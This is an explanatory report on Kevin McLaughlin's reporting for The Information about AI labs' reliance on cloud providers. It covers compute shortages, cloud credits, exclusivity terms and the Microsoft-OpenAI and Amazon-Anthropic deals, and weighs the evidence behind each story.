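# Kevin McLaughlin's Reporting on AI Labs' Dependence on Cloud Companies

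## Who is Kevin McLaughlin, and what has he reported about AI labs and cloud companies?

Kevin McLaughlin is a reporter at The Information, a subscription technology news site. He covers business software and cloud computing, which is the renting of computing power over the internet. Since 2022 his beat has included much of the AI industry. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, usually called frontier labs, run those models largely on servers owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known labs. McLaughlin and his co-authors have written about shortages of those servers, the terms that tied OpenAI to Microsoft, and Amazon's and Google's dealings with the labs.

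These are news stories, and McLaughlin has not combined them into an argument. The labs' dependence on cloud companies is a theme that readers can find by comparing the stories. McLaughlin has made no known statement on AI safety or regulation.

### Career

According to his biography at The Information, McLaughlin joined the outlet in 2016 after 11 years covering business technology and cloud computing at CRN, a trade publication. Before that, he worked at the *Bangkok Post*, at the dot-com-era magazine *Business 2.0*, and as a technical writer in France Telecom's research division.

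McLaughlin left The Information in the summer of 2023 and returned on 28 October 2024 as a senior reporter. Amir Efrati, the publication's co-executive editor, announced the return in a memo published by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Efrati called the break a leave of absence and described McLaughlin as instrumental in the early coverage of OpenAI and Microsoft, "alongside Aaron", evidently his frequent co-author Aaron Holmes. Efrati also credited him with reporting that forced out the chief executive of the software company DataRobot, and with predicting that another company would buy the messaging firm Slack. Because the memo is an employer's welcome, it lists his successes and omits any failures, but it does show that his editors value his sources inside companies.

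The break also explains why McLaughlin did not cover Amazon's first investment in Anthropic, in September 2023, or the OpenAI board's firing and reinstatement of its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November.

### What a lab buys from a cloud provider

Labs mainly rent time on specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, though Amazon and Google design their own chips. The chips are installed in data centres with the power, cooling and networking needed to use thousands of them at once. People in the industry call all of this "compute".

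Labs use compute to train models and to run them. A model is a very large set of numbers. In training, the lab repeatedly feeds it data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. The chips must constantly exchange these adjustments, so a big training run needs thousands of tightly linked chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Each answer needs only a small group of chips, which can be almost anywhere, but the work is ongoing and grows with each new customer.

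A shortage of compute for training delays the next model, which outsiders may never notice. If there is too little compute for inference, paying customers run into error messages and usage limits the same day.

The deal that Amazon and Anthropic announced in April 2026 covers both uses. Anthropic already had more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at work to "train and serve" its Claude models, IT Brief Australia reported, and the agreement added inference capacity in Asia and Europe. The companies expected nearly a gigawatt of Trainium capacity by the end of the year. (Large deals now come in gigawatts because electricity is a handier measure of a data centre's size than a count of chips.)

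AI labs could in principle own their computing infrastructure, but data centres take years and billions of dollars to build, and the cloud providers already had them. That may change slightly. Anissa Gardizy of The Information reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was assembling a data centre team and had discussed securing at least 10 gigawatts of capacity.

Two contract terms come up repeatedly. Cloud credits are prepaid or free use of one provider's servers, and a lab cannot spend them elsewhere. Exclusivity requires a lab to use only one provider, or to sell its models only through that provider.

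One company can be a lab's supplier, investor, reseller and competitor at once, as Amazon is to Anthropic. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic. It had invested $8 billion in the lab by April 2026 and then put in another $5 billion. It sells Claude through Bedrock, a service of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It also develops its own models, called Nova, which Catherine Perloff of The Information described in January 2026 as a reliable and cheap alternative to the best models, but not a full replacement for them.

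The reselling is the least obvious of these. Suppose a bank wants to use Claude. It can sign a contract with Anthropic, or it can turn Claude on in its existing AWS account, where it already trusts the billing and security. The second route is easier, and it brings Anthropic customers that its own sales staff might never reach. In return, Amazon takes a cut of the sale. Sri Muppidi and Perloff reported in February 2026, also for The Information, that Anthropic expected to share up to $6.4 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2027 under such arrangements, on top of at least $80 billion in server bills through 2029. Both figures are company forecasts, and the $80 billion comes from the most optimistic ones. Amazon has since expanded this option, and customers in regulated industries can now run Claude on AWS equipment inside their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic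 extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

AI labs and cloud providers have reasons to work together even when they compete. A young lab needs more compute than its revenue can pay for, and a cloud provider has servers, cash and many corporate customers. By investing in the lab, the provider secures a very large customer. It also protects itself in case the lab leaves or raises its prices by keeping its own models and selling those of the lab's rivals. An AWS executive told Haranas (2026) that Bedrock carries more than a hundred models, including OpenAI's (*AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). Microsoft similarly invests in OpenAI, supplies it and competes with it. It took a 27% stake in October 2025, while OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud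 as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. Microsoft also sells an AI assistant, Copilot, to many of the organizations that OpenAI wants as customers.

The roles conflict most when servers are scarce. While Anthropic is training on an Amazon chip, Amazon can't use that chip to serve Bedrock customers or train Nova, so it has to decide who waits. Several of McLaughlin's stories are about decisions like this at cloud companies.

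### The stories

The table lists his stories on these subjects and some on closely related ones. His author page shows titles without dates, so dates marked "about" are estimates based on nearby news items that can be dated. "Free Rent", for example, appears next to news of OpenAI's launch of an image-generation service for developers in early November 2022.

| Date | Story | Co-authors | Subject |
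|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Report of a global Azure shortage | unconfirmed | Microsoft's cloud runs short of servers |
| About November 2022 | "Free Rent: OpenAI Deal Shows One Way Microsoft Seeds Its Cloud" | Aaron Holmes | The credits in Microsoft's OpenAI deal |
| March 2023 | Report on Microsoft's rationing of AI hardware | unconfirmed | Microsoft's own teams compete for chips |
| March 2023 | "Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers" | unconfirmed | Microsoft and OpenAI as rival sellers |
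| November 2024 | "Amazon Develops Video AI Model, Hedging Its Reliance on Anthropic" | Anissa Gardizy | Amazon builds an alternative to its partner |
| About December 2024 | "Nvidia Says It Could Build a Cloud Business Rivaling AWS. Is That Possible?" | Anissa Gardizy | A chip supplier as a possible cloud rival |
| About December 2024 | "Microsoft Eyeing Alternatives to OpenAI in Copilot Product" | none listed (short brief) | Microsoft looks beyond OpenAI's models |
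| April 2025 | "AWS Faces Backlash Over Limits on Anthropic's AI" | Stephanie Palazzolo | Customers hit limits on Claude |
| July 2025 | "Google Finds a Crack in Amazon's Cloud Dominance" | none | Google's gains on AWS |
| July 2025 | "AWS, Google Race to Fill the Gaps in Their AI Clouds" | Aaron Holmes | Companion piece on both clouds' weak spots |
| 4 December 2025 | "AWS' AI Fallback Plan" | Aaron Holmes | Newsletter item on Amazon's AI strategy |
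| About January 2026 | "How Amazon Is Pulling Ahead of OpenAI With AI Shopping Agents" | Ann Gehan | Amazon and OpenAI as competitors in retail |
| About February 2026 | "Microsoft and Other Software Firms Plot Defense Against New OpenAI, Anthropic Threat" | Aaron Holmes, Nick Wingfield | Labs move into business software |
| About March 2026 | "AWS Accelerates Internal AI Agents Following Staff Cuts" | none | Amazon's cloud unit automates its own work |
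| 26 March 2026 | "Microsoft Freezes Hiring in Major Cloud and Sales Groups" | Aaron Holmes | A hiring stop that includes Azure |
| About April 2026 | "Startup That Helps Developers Pick AI Models Nears $1.3 Billion Valuation" | Julia Hornstein, Stephanie Palazzolo | A business built on switching between models |

Holmes was probably McLaughlin's partner on the two March 2023 stories, judging by Efrati's remark. Azure had also had a capacity shortage before the one in 2022. The Information's *Kevin McLaughlin* page includes a brief from about 2020 on Microsoft's announcement that the earlier shortage had ended.

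The 2026 stories address the subject indirectly. In the hiring story, McLaughlin and Holmes reported that Microsoft executives had told managers in Azure and in the North American sales groups to suspend new hiring. They noted that Microsoft often slows hiring towards the end of its fiscal year, so the freeze alone is weak evidence about the AI business. The story about software firms is more relevant because it covers labs that compete with companies such as Microsoft while renting servers from them. Around the same time, McLaughlin's page at The Information carried a brief on the departure of a product leader for Amazon's AI chips, who was an early employee of Annapurna Labs, the chip startup that Amazon bought in 2015 for $350 million. More stories have been added to his archive since April.

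His colleagues at The Information wrote several of the year's main stories on contracts between AI labs and cloud companies. In May 2026, Muppidi, Erin Woo and Efrati reported that Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years. A week earlier, Holmes and Muppidi had described how Microsoft and OpenAI avoided a legal fight over OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon. McLaughlin did not share a byline on either story.

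### How to read this kind of reporting

Most of these stories rely on unnamed insiders or internal documents, and nearly all are behind a paywall. Non-subscribers see only the headline, byline and a paragraph or two, and depend on other outlets' summaries for the rest, so they can check only some of the reporting.

The opening of "Free Rent", which The Information lets everyone read, begins with the public facts that Microsoft said in 2019 it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and that OpenAI agreed to develop its products exclusively on Azure. It then reports that OpenAI had barely generated revenue as an Azure customer, "according to internal data viewed by The Information". The reporters attribute this to the many credits included in the deal. An outsider can therefore establish what McLaughlin and Holmes claimed, roughly when, and that they say they saw data, but the opening does not give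 the amount of revenue, the period it covers or the size of the credits. The explanation is plausible and fits the data, but the passage gives no separate source for it, so it deserves slightly less confidence than the revenue claim.

Stories that rest on people need a slightly different test, which is whether those people were in a position to know what they claimed. For the hiring freeze, McLaughlin and Holmes cited "three current employees with direct knowledge of the decision". That is decent evidence that the freeze happened, since such employees would know about an instruction to stop hiring. It would be weaker evidence of why Microsoft's leadership wanted one. Similarly, an engineer knows whether their own team is waiting for chips, but may be guessing about shortages in the rest of the company.

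Other outlets' summaries of a story by The Information often include details from behind the paywall, but they don't confirm the story. Confirmation requires another source, such as a company statement, a securities filing or a second newsroom with its own sources. McLaughlin's page also includes a brief on Copilot that appears to relay another outlet's reporting. It has no "exclusive" label, and in its one-line summary Microsoft "is said to be looking" to replace OpenAI's models, which is how reporters usually write when they are relaying someone else's scoop. The brief is therefore poor evidence of anything McLaughlin found out himself.

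Well over a year after the April 2025 story about limits on Claude, The Information's *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft* described Bedrock in early 2025 as buggy, with customers getting repeated error messages and sometimes waiting weeks for capacity. This also supports the earlier story, but it comes from the same newsroom and again from unnamed people, possibly some of the same ones, so it is weaker evidence than an admission from Amazon would be.

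Sources also tend to talk to reporters when something has gone wrong. Customers complain when a service fails them, and employees have little reason to tell a journalist that there were enough servers this month. A series of stories about shortages and quarrels is therefore good evidence that they happened, but much weaker evidence of how common they were.

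## Does the reporting show that compute is the main bottleneck for AI labs?

McLaughlin's reporting only partly shows that compute is the main bottleneck for AI labs. His stories are good evidence that compute shortages make customers wait for services and make cloud providers' own teams compete for chips. They offer little evidence on whether shortages slow down labs' research, the effect that matters most for how fast AI advances.

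### July 2022: Azure runs short of servers

In July 2022 McLaughlin reported in The Information that more than two dozen Azure data centres around the world had limited capacity for customers. He cited two Microsoft managers dealing with the problem and an engineer at a major customer. One of the managers expected more than half a dozen of the sites, including an important one in central Washington state, to have limited capacity until early 2023. Microsoft had more than 200 data centres at the time, according to Petri's *Microsoft Azure Reportedly Experiencing Capacity Shortages Amid Global Supply Chain Issues*, so the shortage affected roughly one in eight.

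Demand for cloud services had grown quickly since the pandemic began, while a worldwide chip shortage delayed new servers. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft faces claims of Azure capacity issues, regional limits* (2022) listed another cause, Microsoft's support for Ukraine, which included moving government ministries' networks onto its cloud. Petri, citing *The Telegraph*, noted that two Azure regions in Britain had stopped selling virtual machines and a database service to new customers.

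Those are ordinary rented servers, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. The episode is therefore not direct evidence about AI labs, but it shows that a cloud provider can run short of servers for months even without demand from AI.

Microsoft did not dispute the report. A spokesperson said the company had seen "unprecedented growth" and was installing servers faster. If it had to restrict capacity, it would cut free trials and internal workloads before limiting existing customers.

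### March 2023: Microsoft rations AI hardware

Eight months later, Aaron Holmes and McLaughlin reported in The Information, citing three current Microsoft employees, that the company was short of servers to run GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Microsoft had already put GPT-4 into Bing's chatbot and was days away from announcing GPT-4 tools for Office 365. To keep enough capacity for both, it rationed the hardware among internal teams building other AI tools.

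Employees are good sources on the shortage, but the evidence about its effect on customers is thinner. One customer described a long wait for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sold through Azure, and Holmes and McLaughlin wrote only that the shortage "may be affecting" customers.

This was a shortage of compute for inference. It does not follow that OpenAI's researchers lacked chips to train their next model.

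### April 2025: customers hit limits on Claude

The April 2025 story, by McLaughlin and Stephanie Palazzolo, was about Bedrock. Founders and executives at four AWS customers, and two consulting firms with clients on AWS, told The Information that Bedrock put arbitrary limits on their use of Claude and lacked features they wanted. Some customers had seen error messages increasingly often over the previous year and a half, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For ‘Fair Access,’ Not Capacity Constraints*. The limits suggested that AWS either had too few servers or was holding some back for large customers. People inside AWS had called the capacity problems a "disaster", according to The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits*.

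Kate Vorys, a spokesperson for Amazon Web Services (AWS), said it was "false" that the limits were a response to scarce capacity. She said tens of thousands of customers used Anthropic's models through Bedrock, and the limits gave them all "fair access". One large AWS customer also told the reporters it had experienced no constraints.

The denial was somewhat plausible. Online services commonly cap usage so that one customer can't slow things down for the rest, even when they have servers to spare. Some of the complaints were also about software. For example, Bedrock lacked prompt caching, which stores text the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to process it again. And six dissatisfied sources can't show how common the problem was among tens of thousands of customers. The customer with no complaints is weak evidence too, because AWS might have reserved servers for such a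 large customer.

Stronger evidence came from an internal AWS document of July 2025, which Business Insider obtained and described in *Amazon AI Capacity Crunch Pushed Customers to Rivals Like Google*. The document described "critical capacity constraints" in Bedrock, according to a summary in ARPU's *Why Are Epic Games and Other Customers Leaving Amazon for Google?*. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had moved a $10 million project to Google Cloud after AWS failed to give it a large enough quota, the amount of AI computing a customer may use. Atlassian, a software company, and GovTech Singapore, a government agency, were waiting for larger quotas, and the delays held up at least $52.6 million in projected sales.

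That makes Amazon's denial hard to believe, though the document was written three months after the denial and demand may have jumped in between. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told investors after the second quarter of 2025 that shortages of electricity and chips would take several quarters to fix, according to an unsigned market report, *Amazon Warns AI Capacity Limits, Stock Retreats*.

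A shortage of compute does not explain every customer AWS lost. Thomson Reuters chose Google for one of its AI products because its tests showed AWS running 15% to 30% slower, and because AWS did not have certain government certifications. The Decoder noted that the startups Lovable and Praxis AI were switching from Bedrock to Anthropic's own service. Anthropic used AWS as its main cloud provider, so part of the shortage may have come from how Amazon divided its chips between Anthropic and Bedrock, not from a lack of chips for Claude as a whole.

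### 2026: a new shortage, then unsold servers

McLaughlin's colleagues Holmes, Anissa Gardizy and Palazzolo covered the next GPU shortage in The Information in 2026. They reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and their biggest customers. Smaller firms, including startups with plenty of venture capital, had to compete for the remaining servers at higher prices. The problem was serious enough that Hemant Taneja of the investment firm General Catalyst surveyed founders about their access to compute.

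The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates by about 30% on 1 June, and AWS raised the price of reserved blocks of GPU time by about 20% from 1 July, according to Pan Lingfei's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. In the autumn, the financial news service Newsquawk relayed another report by The Information, that AWS had told its own engineers to use fewer processors and AI chips so that paying customers would have enough. Amazon had not confirmed the report. If the report is true, AWS was doing what Microsoft had promised to do in 2022.

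Anthropic had also recently introduced limits on Claude that frustrated many customers, according to *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester. Limits like these can result from financial pressure as well as a shortage of chips. Forrester mentioned them while arguing that AI companies still sold some usage below cost, and a company that loses money on heavy users has a reason to restrict them even when it has spare chips.

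A lab that runs short of compute can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The last option has been expensive for Anthropic. In November 2026, the company added its third-quarter results to its IPO prospectus. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company mainly blamed compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

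Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, is a better measure of the shortage than its loss for the quarter. The margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive compute. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

Anthropic got its chips, then, but paid a premium for them. Its revenue still grew 47% in three months, to $17 billion. That was well below the previous quarter's 144% growth, but it isn't clear that compute was the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to other causes, such as strong competition from OpenAI and several Claude models that users disliked.

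Anthropic has signed large long-term contracts to avoid the short-term prices. Its November filing lists about $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Weeks later, on 30 November, The Information described a "sudden overhang of supply" in Nvidia chips. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社), *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026). New American export controls had left surplus chips in the US market, while higher financing costs and delays in building data centres had weakened demand. By 3 December, The Information reported that some AI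 developers were renting out servers they did not need.

The surplus may not have reached the frontier labs. Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX, which rents GPUs to Anthropic among others, had cut its prices for small clusters, but said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. As a seller, Musk has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is plausible because small leftover clusters can't replace one large cluster in a big training run. The Information also reported that startups that rent capacity and resell it for inference were finding it harder to get enough in November, and that some had begun to buy their own chips.

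### Do shortages hold back research?

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models depends on access to enormous and growing amounts of compute. It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Of everything in the company's financial disclosures, this is the most relevant to the research question. But companies fill this part of a prospectus with things that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic depends on its suppliers for research, but not that a supplier has ever delayed a model.

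Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team that worked on controlling very capable AI, gave more direct testimony. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. His first-hand account concerns only one team, though, and the shortage was at least partly due to OpenAI's own choice of which projects got chips. If Microsoft had supplied more servers, OpenAI might have given them to other projects.

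Some evidence also suggests that compute is not the main bottleneck. Faisal (2026) reports in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that part of the capacity developers were reselling in December 2026 sat idle between training runs. One seller was a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month. Such a company had more chips than it could use at the time. However, nobody has named the sellers, and a startup of that size is far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

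A record of a lab postponing a training run for lack of chips would be better evidence, as would figures on how long its researchers wait to run experiments. Labs have little reason to publish either. A shortage also need not affect research first, because a lab can move chips between training and serving customers. Tight limits on Claude might therefore mean that Anthropic was short of compute everywhere, or that it was restricting customers to protect its research.

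### Electricity, money, talent and ideas

Electricity is better understood as part of compute than as a separate bottleneck. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, argues that access to energy determines cloud companies' market share, and that Amazon has secured more energy than any cloud provider except Google. The scarce part of compute keeps changing. In 2022 it was ordinary servers, and in 2023 it was the hardware for running GPT-4. By June 2026 the problems included memory and the packaging that joins chips together, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). In November, delays in building data centres were helping to push chip prices down. Counting only GPUs that month would have overstated the usable compute, because some of them had no data centre to run in.

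A lack of money did not limit Anthropic in the short run. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it was still paying extra for short-term capacity. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves at the end of June. For the smaller startups that Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo described, it is harder to separate a lack of compute from a lack of money, because a compute shortage affects them largely through higher prices.

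Over a longer period, money matters a great deal even to Anthropic. Its commitments are about six times the money it had on hand, and it will have to pay most of them out of revenue it has not yet earned. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time, while its own obligations remain. If demand slows, Anthropic will have more compute than it needs.

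Talent and research ideas are the hardest to compare with compute, because each can partly replace the other. In 2026, The Information ran the headline *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*. A lab that halves its inference costs can serve about twice as many users for the same money, much as if it had doubled its supply of chips. But researchers also need chips to test such ideas, so a lack of compute can look like a lack of ideas. McLaughlin's sources, who are cloud employees and customers, notice when servers run out, but they aren't positioned to know whether a lab is short of good researchers or promising ideas.

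## What power do cloud companies gain by investing in AI labs?

A cloud provider that invests in a lab can gain influence over where the lab rents its servers and how it sells its models. There is far less evidence that investors influence research or safety. A provider can also become dependent on a lab if it builds its products and sales forecasts around that lab.

### Credits and a price of zero

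In "Free Rent", their story for The Information, McLaughlin and Holmes wrote that Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI had looked like a big win over Amazon and Google. By the time of the story, OpenAI was earning tens of millions of dollars from its own customers, but its credits let it train models practically for free, so Azure earned almost nothing from OpenAI.

A hypothetical example shows why an investor might accept that. Suppose a cloud provider invests 100 in a lab, 40 in cash and 60 in credits. Honouring the credits costs the provider only 30, because the normal price of a server includes a profit margin and some servers would otherwise stand idle. The lab gets 100 worth of cash and computing, and the provider spends 70 to get shares priced at 100.

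A rival cloud company could offer the lab the same servers at cost, for 30, and still lose the business, because the lab would have to spend cash instead of using credits it has already paid for in shares. To compete, the rival would have to charge nothing, and it would then lose 30 without getting any shares. It might do better to invest in the lab too.

The provider could also pay the whole 100 in cash, on condition that the lab spends 60 of it on the provider's servers. It would get 60 back and spend 30 running the servers, so its net cost would again be 70, but it could now report 60 in cloud sales. Azure's missing revenue therefore depended partly on how Microsoft structured the deal, and does not show that the deal was bad.

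The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships, and found many such spending promises. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) calls the practice "circular spending". Anthropic's September 2023 contract, for example, reportedly committed it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, as much as Amazon had agreed to invest. One provider noted internally that its risk was low because it could resell the servers or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

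This supports the mechanism in "Free Rent" with evidence from the companies' own documents, but it does not confirm how little OpenAI paid Azure. The FTC anonymised or removed many details, and where its staff relied on press coverage, they sometimes cited The Information. The report also has less authority than a ruling. The staff made no finding about illegal conduct, and Ferguson (2025), joined by another commissioner, dissented in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

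Credits cost the provider little only while it has spare servers. In a shortage, it could rent the lab's servers to a paying customer instead, so 60 in credits costs it close to 60. In a document the FTC obtained, one provider complained that scarce GPUs were being "disproportionately used by a few large customers" with steep discounts, which encouraged hoarding.

A lab may stay with its provider even after the credits run out, because moving is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure. A change to its public code suggests that it was still moving them 17 months later, according to the FTC staff.

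### Microsoft sells against OpenAI

By March 2023, Microsoft was also competing with OpenAI for customers. In "Partners, Until They Vie for the Same Customers", Holmes and McLaughlin reported that Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models through Azure while OpenAI licensed them directly. Both companies charged the same price, a fraction of a cent per query. The Information reported that Microsoft's salespeople sometimes had to praise OpenAI's technology while trying to lure customers away from OpenAI.

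Microsoft stood to gain whether a customer chose Azure or OpenAI, because it made the sale in the first case and received a share of OpenAI's profits in the second. OpenAI also got something from Azure sales, because the companies shared revenue in both directions, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The regulator spent 15 months examining whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

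An investor can also learn a lot about the lab it competes with. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud provider could see how many customers bought directly from its partner lab, and that it reviewed weekly revenue trends. At least one lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it couldn't launch a new model on its own service first. The FTC did not identify the companies, so these findings may not apply to Microsoft and OpenAI.

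The CMA describes a more specific case, in which OpenAI approached Microsoft in the first half of 2023 about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with Microsoft. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the software company instead built its product on OpenAI's API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The CMA redacted so much of this passage that it is unclear whether Microsoft blocked the collaboration. However, OpenAI did reach an agreement with Apple, and in August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

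### Investors depend on labs too

In November 2024 McLaughlin and Gardizy reported that Amazon had developed a model that could process images and video as well as text. The model would make Amazon less dependent on Claude, which had become popular with AWS customers. The week before, Amazon had said it would double its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion, according to The Information. The reporters cited one person with direct knowledge and two who had spoken with Amazon about its plans.

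The story proved quite accurate. Christy relayed in *Amazon develops video AI model, The Information reports* that Amazon might announce the model, code-named Olympus, at a conference the following week. Amazon introduced its Nova models that week, on 3 December. But Perloff reported that Nova still couldn't fully replace the best models more than a year later, so it gave Amazon only partial protection.

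McLaughlin's brief on Microsoft looking for alternatives to OpenAI in Copilot appears to be second-hand and is weaker evidence, but later events support it. By October 2025, Microsoft was using models from either OpenAI or Anthropic in Copilot and developing its own, according to a remark quoted in *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*.

Cloud providers had seen the risk early. The FTC staff found that one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Executives at one provider had also agreed that it made little sense to pay for their own models on top of investing in a lab. That saves money, but the provider then has no replacement if the lab leaves.

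Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI had changed greatly since "Free Rent". *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud backlog had reached $625 billion by early 2026 and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it. That is about $281 billion from a customer that had once paid Azure almost nothing. If OpenAI can't pay, Microsoft will have to find other customers for a very large number of servers.

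### How the Microsoft–OpenAI terms changed

Microsoft gradually gave up exclusivity and received a large shareholding and a much bigger spending commitment.

| Date | Where OpenAI could rent servers | Where it could offer its models | What Microsoft received or kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Azure only | Its own services and Microsoft's, all hosted on Azure | Exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, share of revenue |
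| January 2025 | Elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity, plus some extra capacity mainly for research and training | API on Azure only | A large new Azure commitment |
| October 2025 | Any provider | API on Azure only, with a few exceptions; other products on any cloud | Stake of about 27%, a further $250 billion of Azure spending, licence extended to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Any provider, with Azure as the primary one | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first | Non-exclusive licence to 2032, capped share of OpenAI's revenue to 2030 |

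Microsoft (2025) announced that the January 2025 change left in place its access to OpenAI's technology, the revenue-sharing and its exclusive right to host the API, all of which would continue until 2030. OpenAI could train a model on another company's servers, but it still had to use Azure when developers paid to use that model through the API.

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, the option to supply new capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere. Microsoft also became free to work alone or with other partners on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically useful work (OpenAI, 2025). The previous contract had evidently restricted Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

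Some exclusivity lasted for six more months. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Azure remained the only host for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests, even when requests came through OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon. Microsoft was also entitled to a share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continued under a cap.

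Microsoft's inability to supply enough servers helps explain why it gave up some control over OpenAI. Holmes and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI had outgrown what Microsoft could provide and had budgeted about $450 billion for servers through 2030. Remaining OpenAI's exclusive supplier would have limited OpenAI's growth and therefore the value of Microsoft's investment.

Microsoft still came away with a stake worth about $135 billion, nearly ten times the $13.8 billion it had invested, GeekWire reported. It may also have used its position as a shareholder to get better terms. In 2024, when OpenAI was planning to restructure into a more conventional company, it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA redacted the exact right Microsoft might have used, but described it as a type of investor protection and considered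 its possible use consistent with a high degree of influence.

A year later, Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring in the same agreement in which OpenAI made the $250 billion commitment. It's plausible that OpenAI made the commitment partly to get Microsoft's support. GeekWire instead explained it as compensation for Microsoft giving up its right of first refusal. Both explanations could be true, and the published terms don't show how much each concession was worth.

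### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon began with weaker rights over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI. It invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud provider but could still use other providers and sell Claude elsewhere. However, Amazon got the right to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues and raise concerns about them, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

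In April 2026, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over the next decade and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*. Anthropic promised to spend at least four dollars for every dollar Amazon might invest, compared with about one in 2023. Most of the money Anthropic spends will have to come from its customers or other investors, so the deal is less circular than the first one.

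Amazon's Trainium chips may tie Anthropic to AWS even without an exclusivity clause. The chips are available only through AWS and need their own software. As the FTC staff pointed out, a lab that wanted to leave would have to change both its provider and the code that runs on the chips.

Still, Anthropic has other big suppliers, including Google, which is also an investor. Anthropic's compute commitments came to roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so the $100 billion is about an eighth of the total. Amazon has more leverage over work that already runs on Trainium than over where Anthropic puts its next data centre.

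Britain's CMA ended its Amazon case without having to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the two companies' combined market share did not reach 25%. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) also found that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under merger law.

### Do investors influence research and safety?

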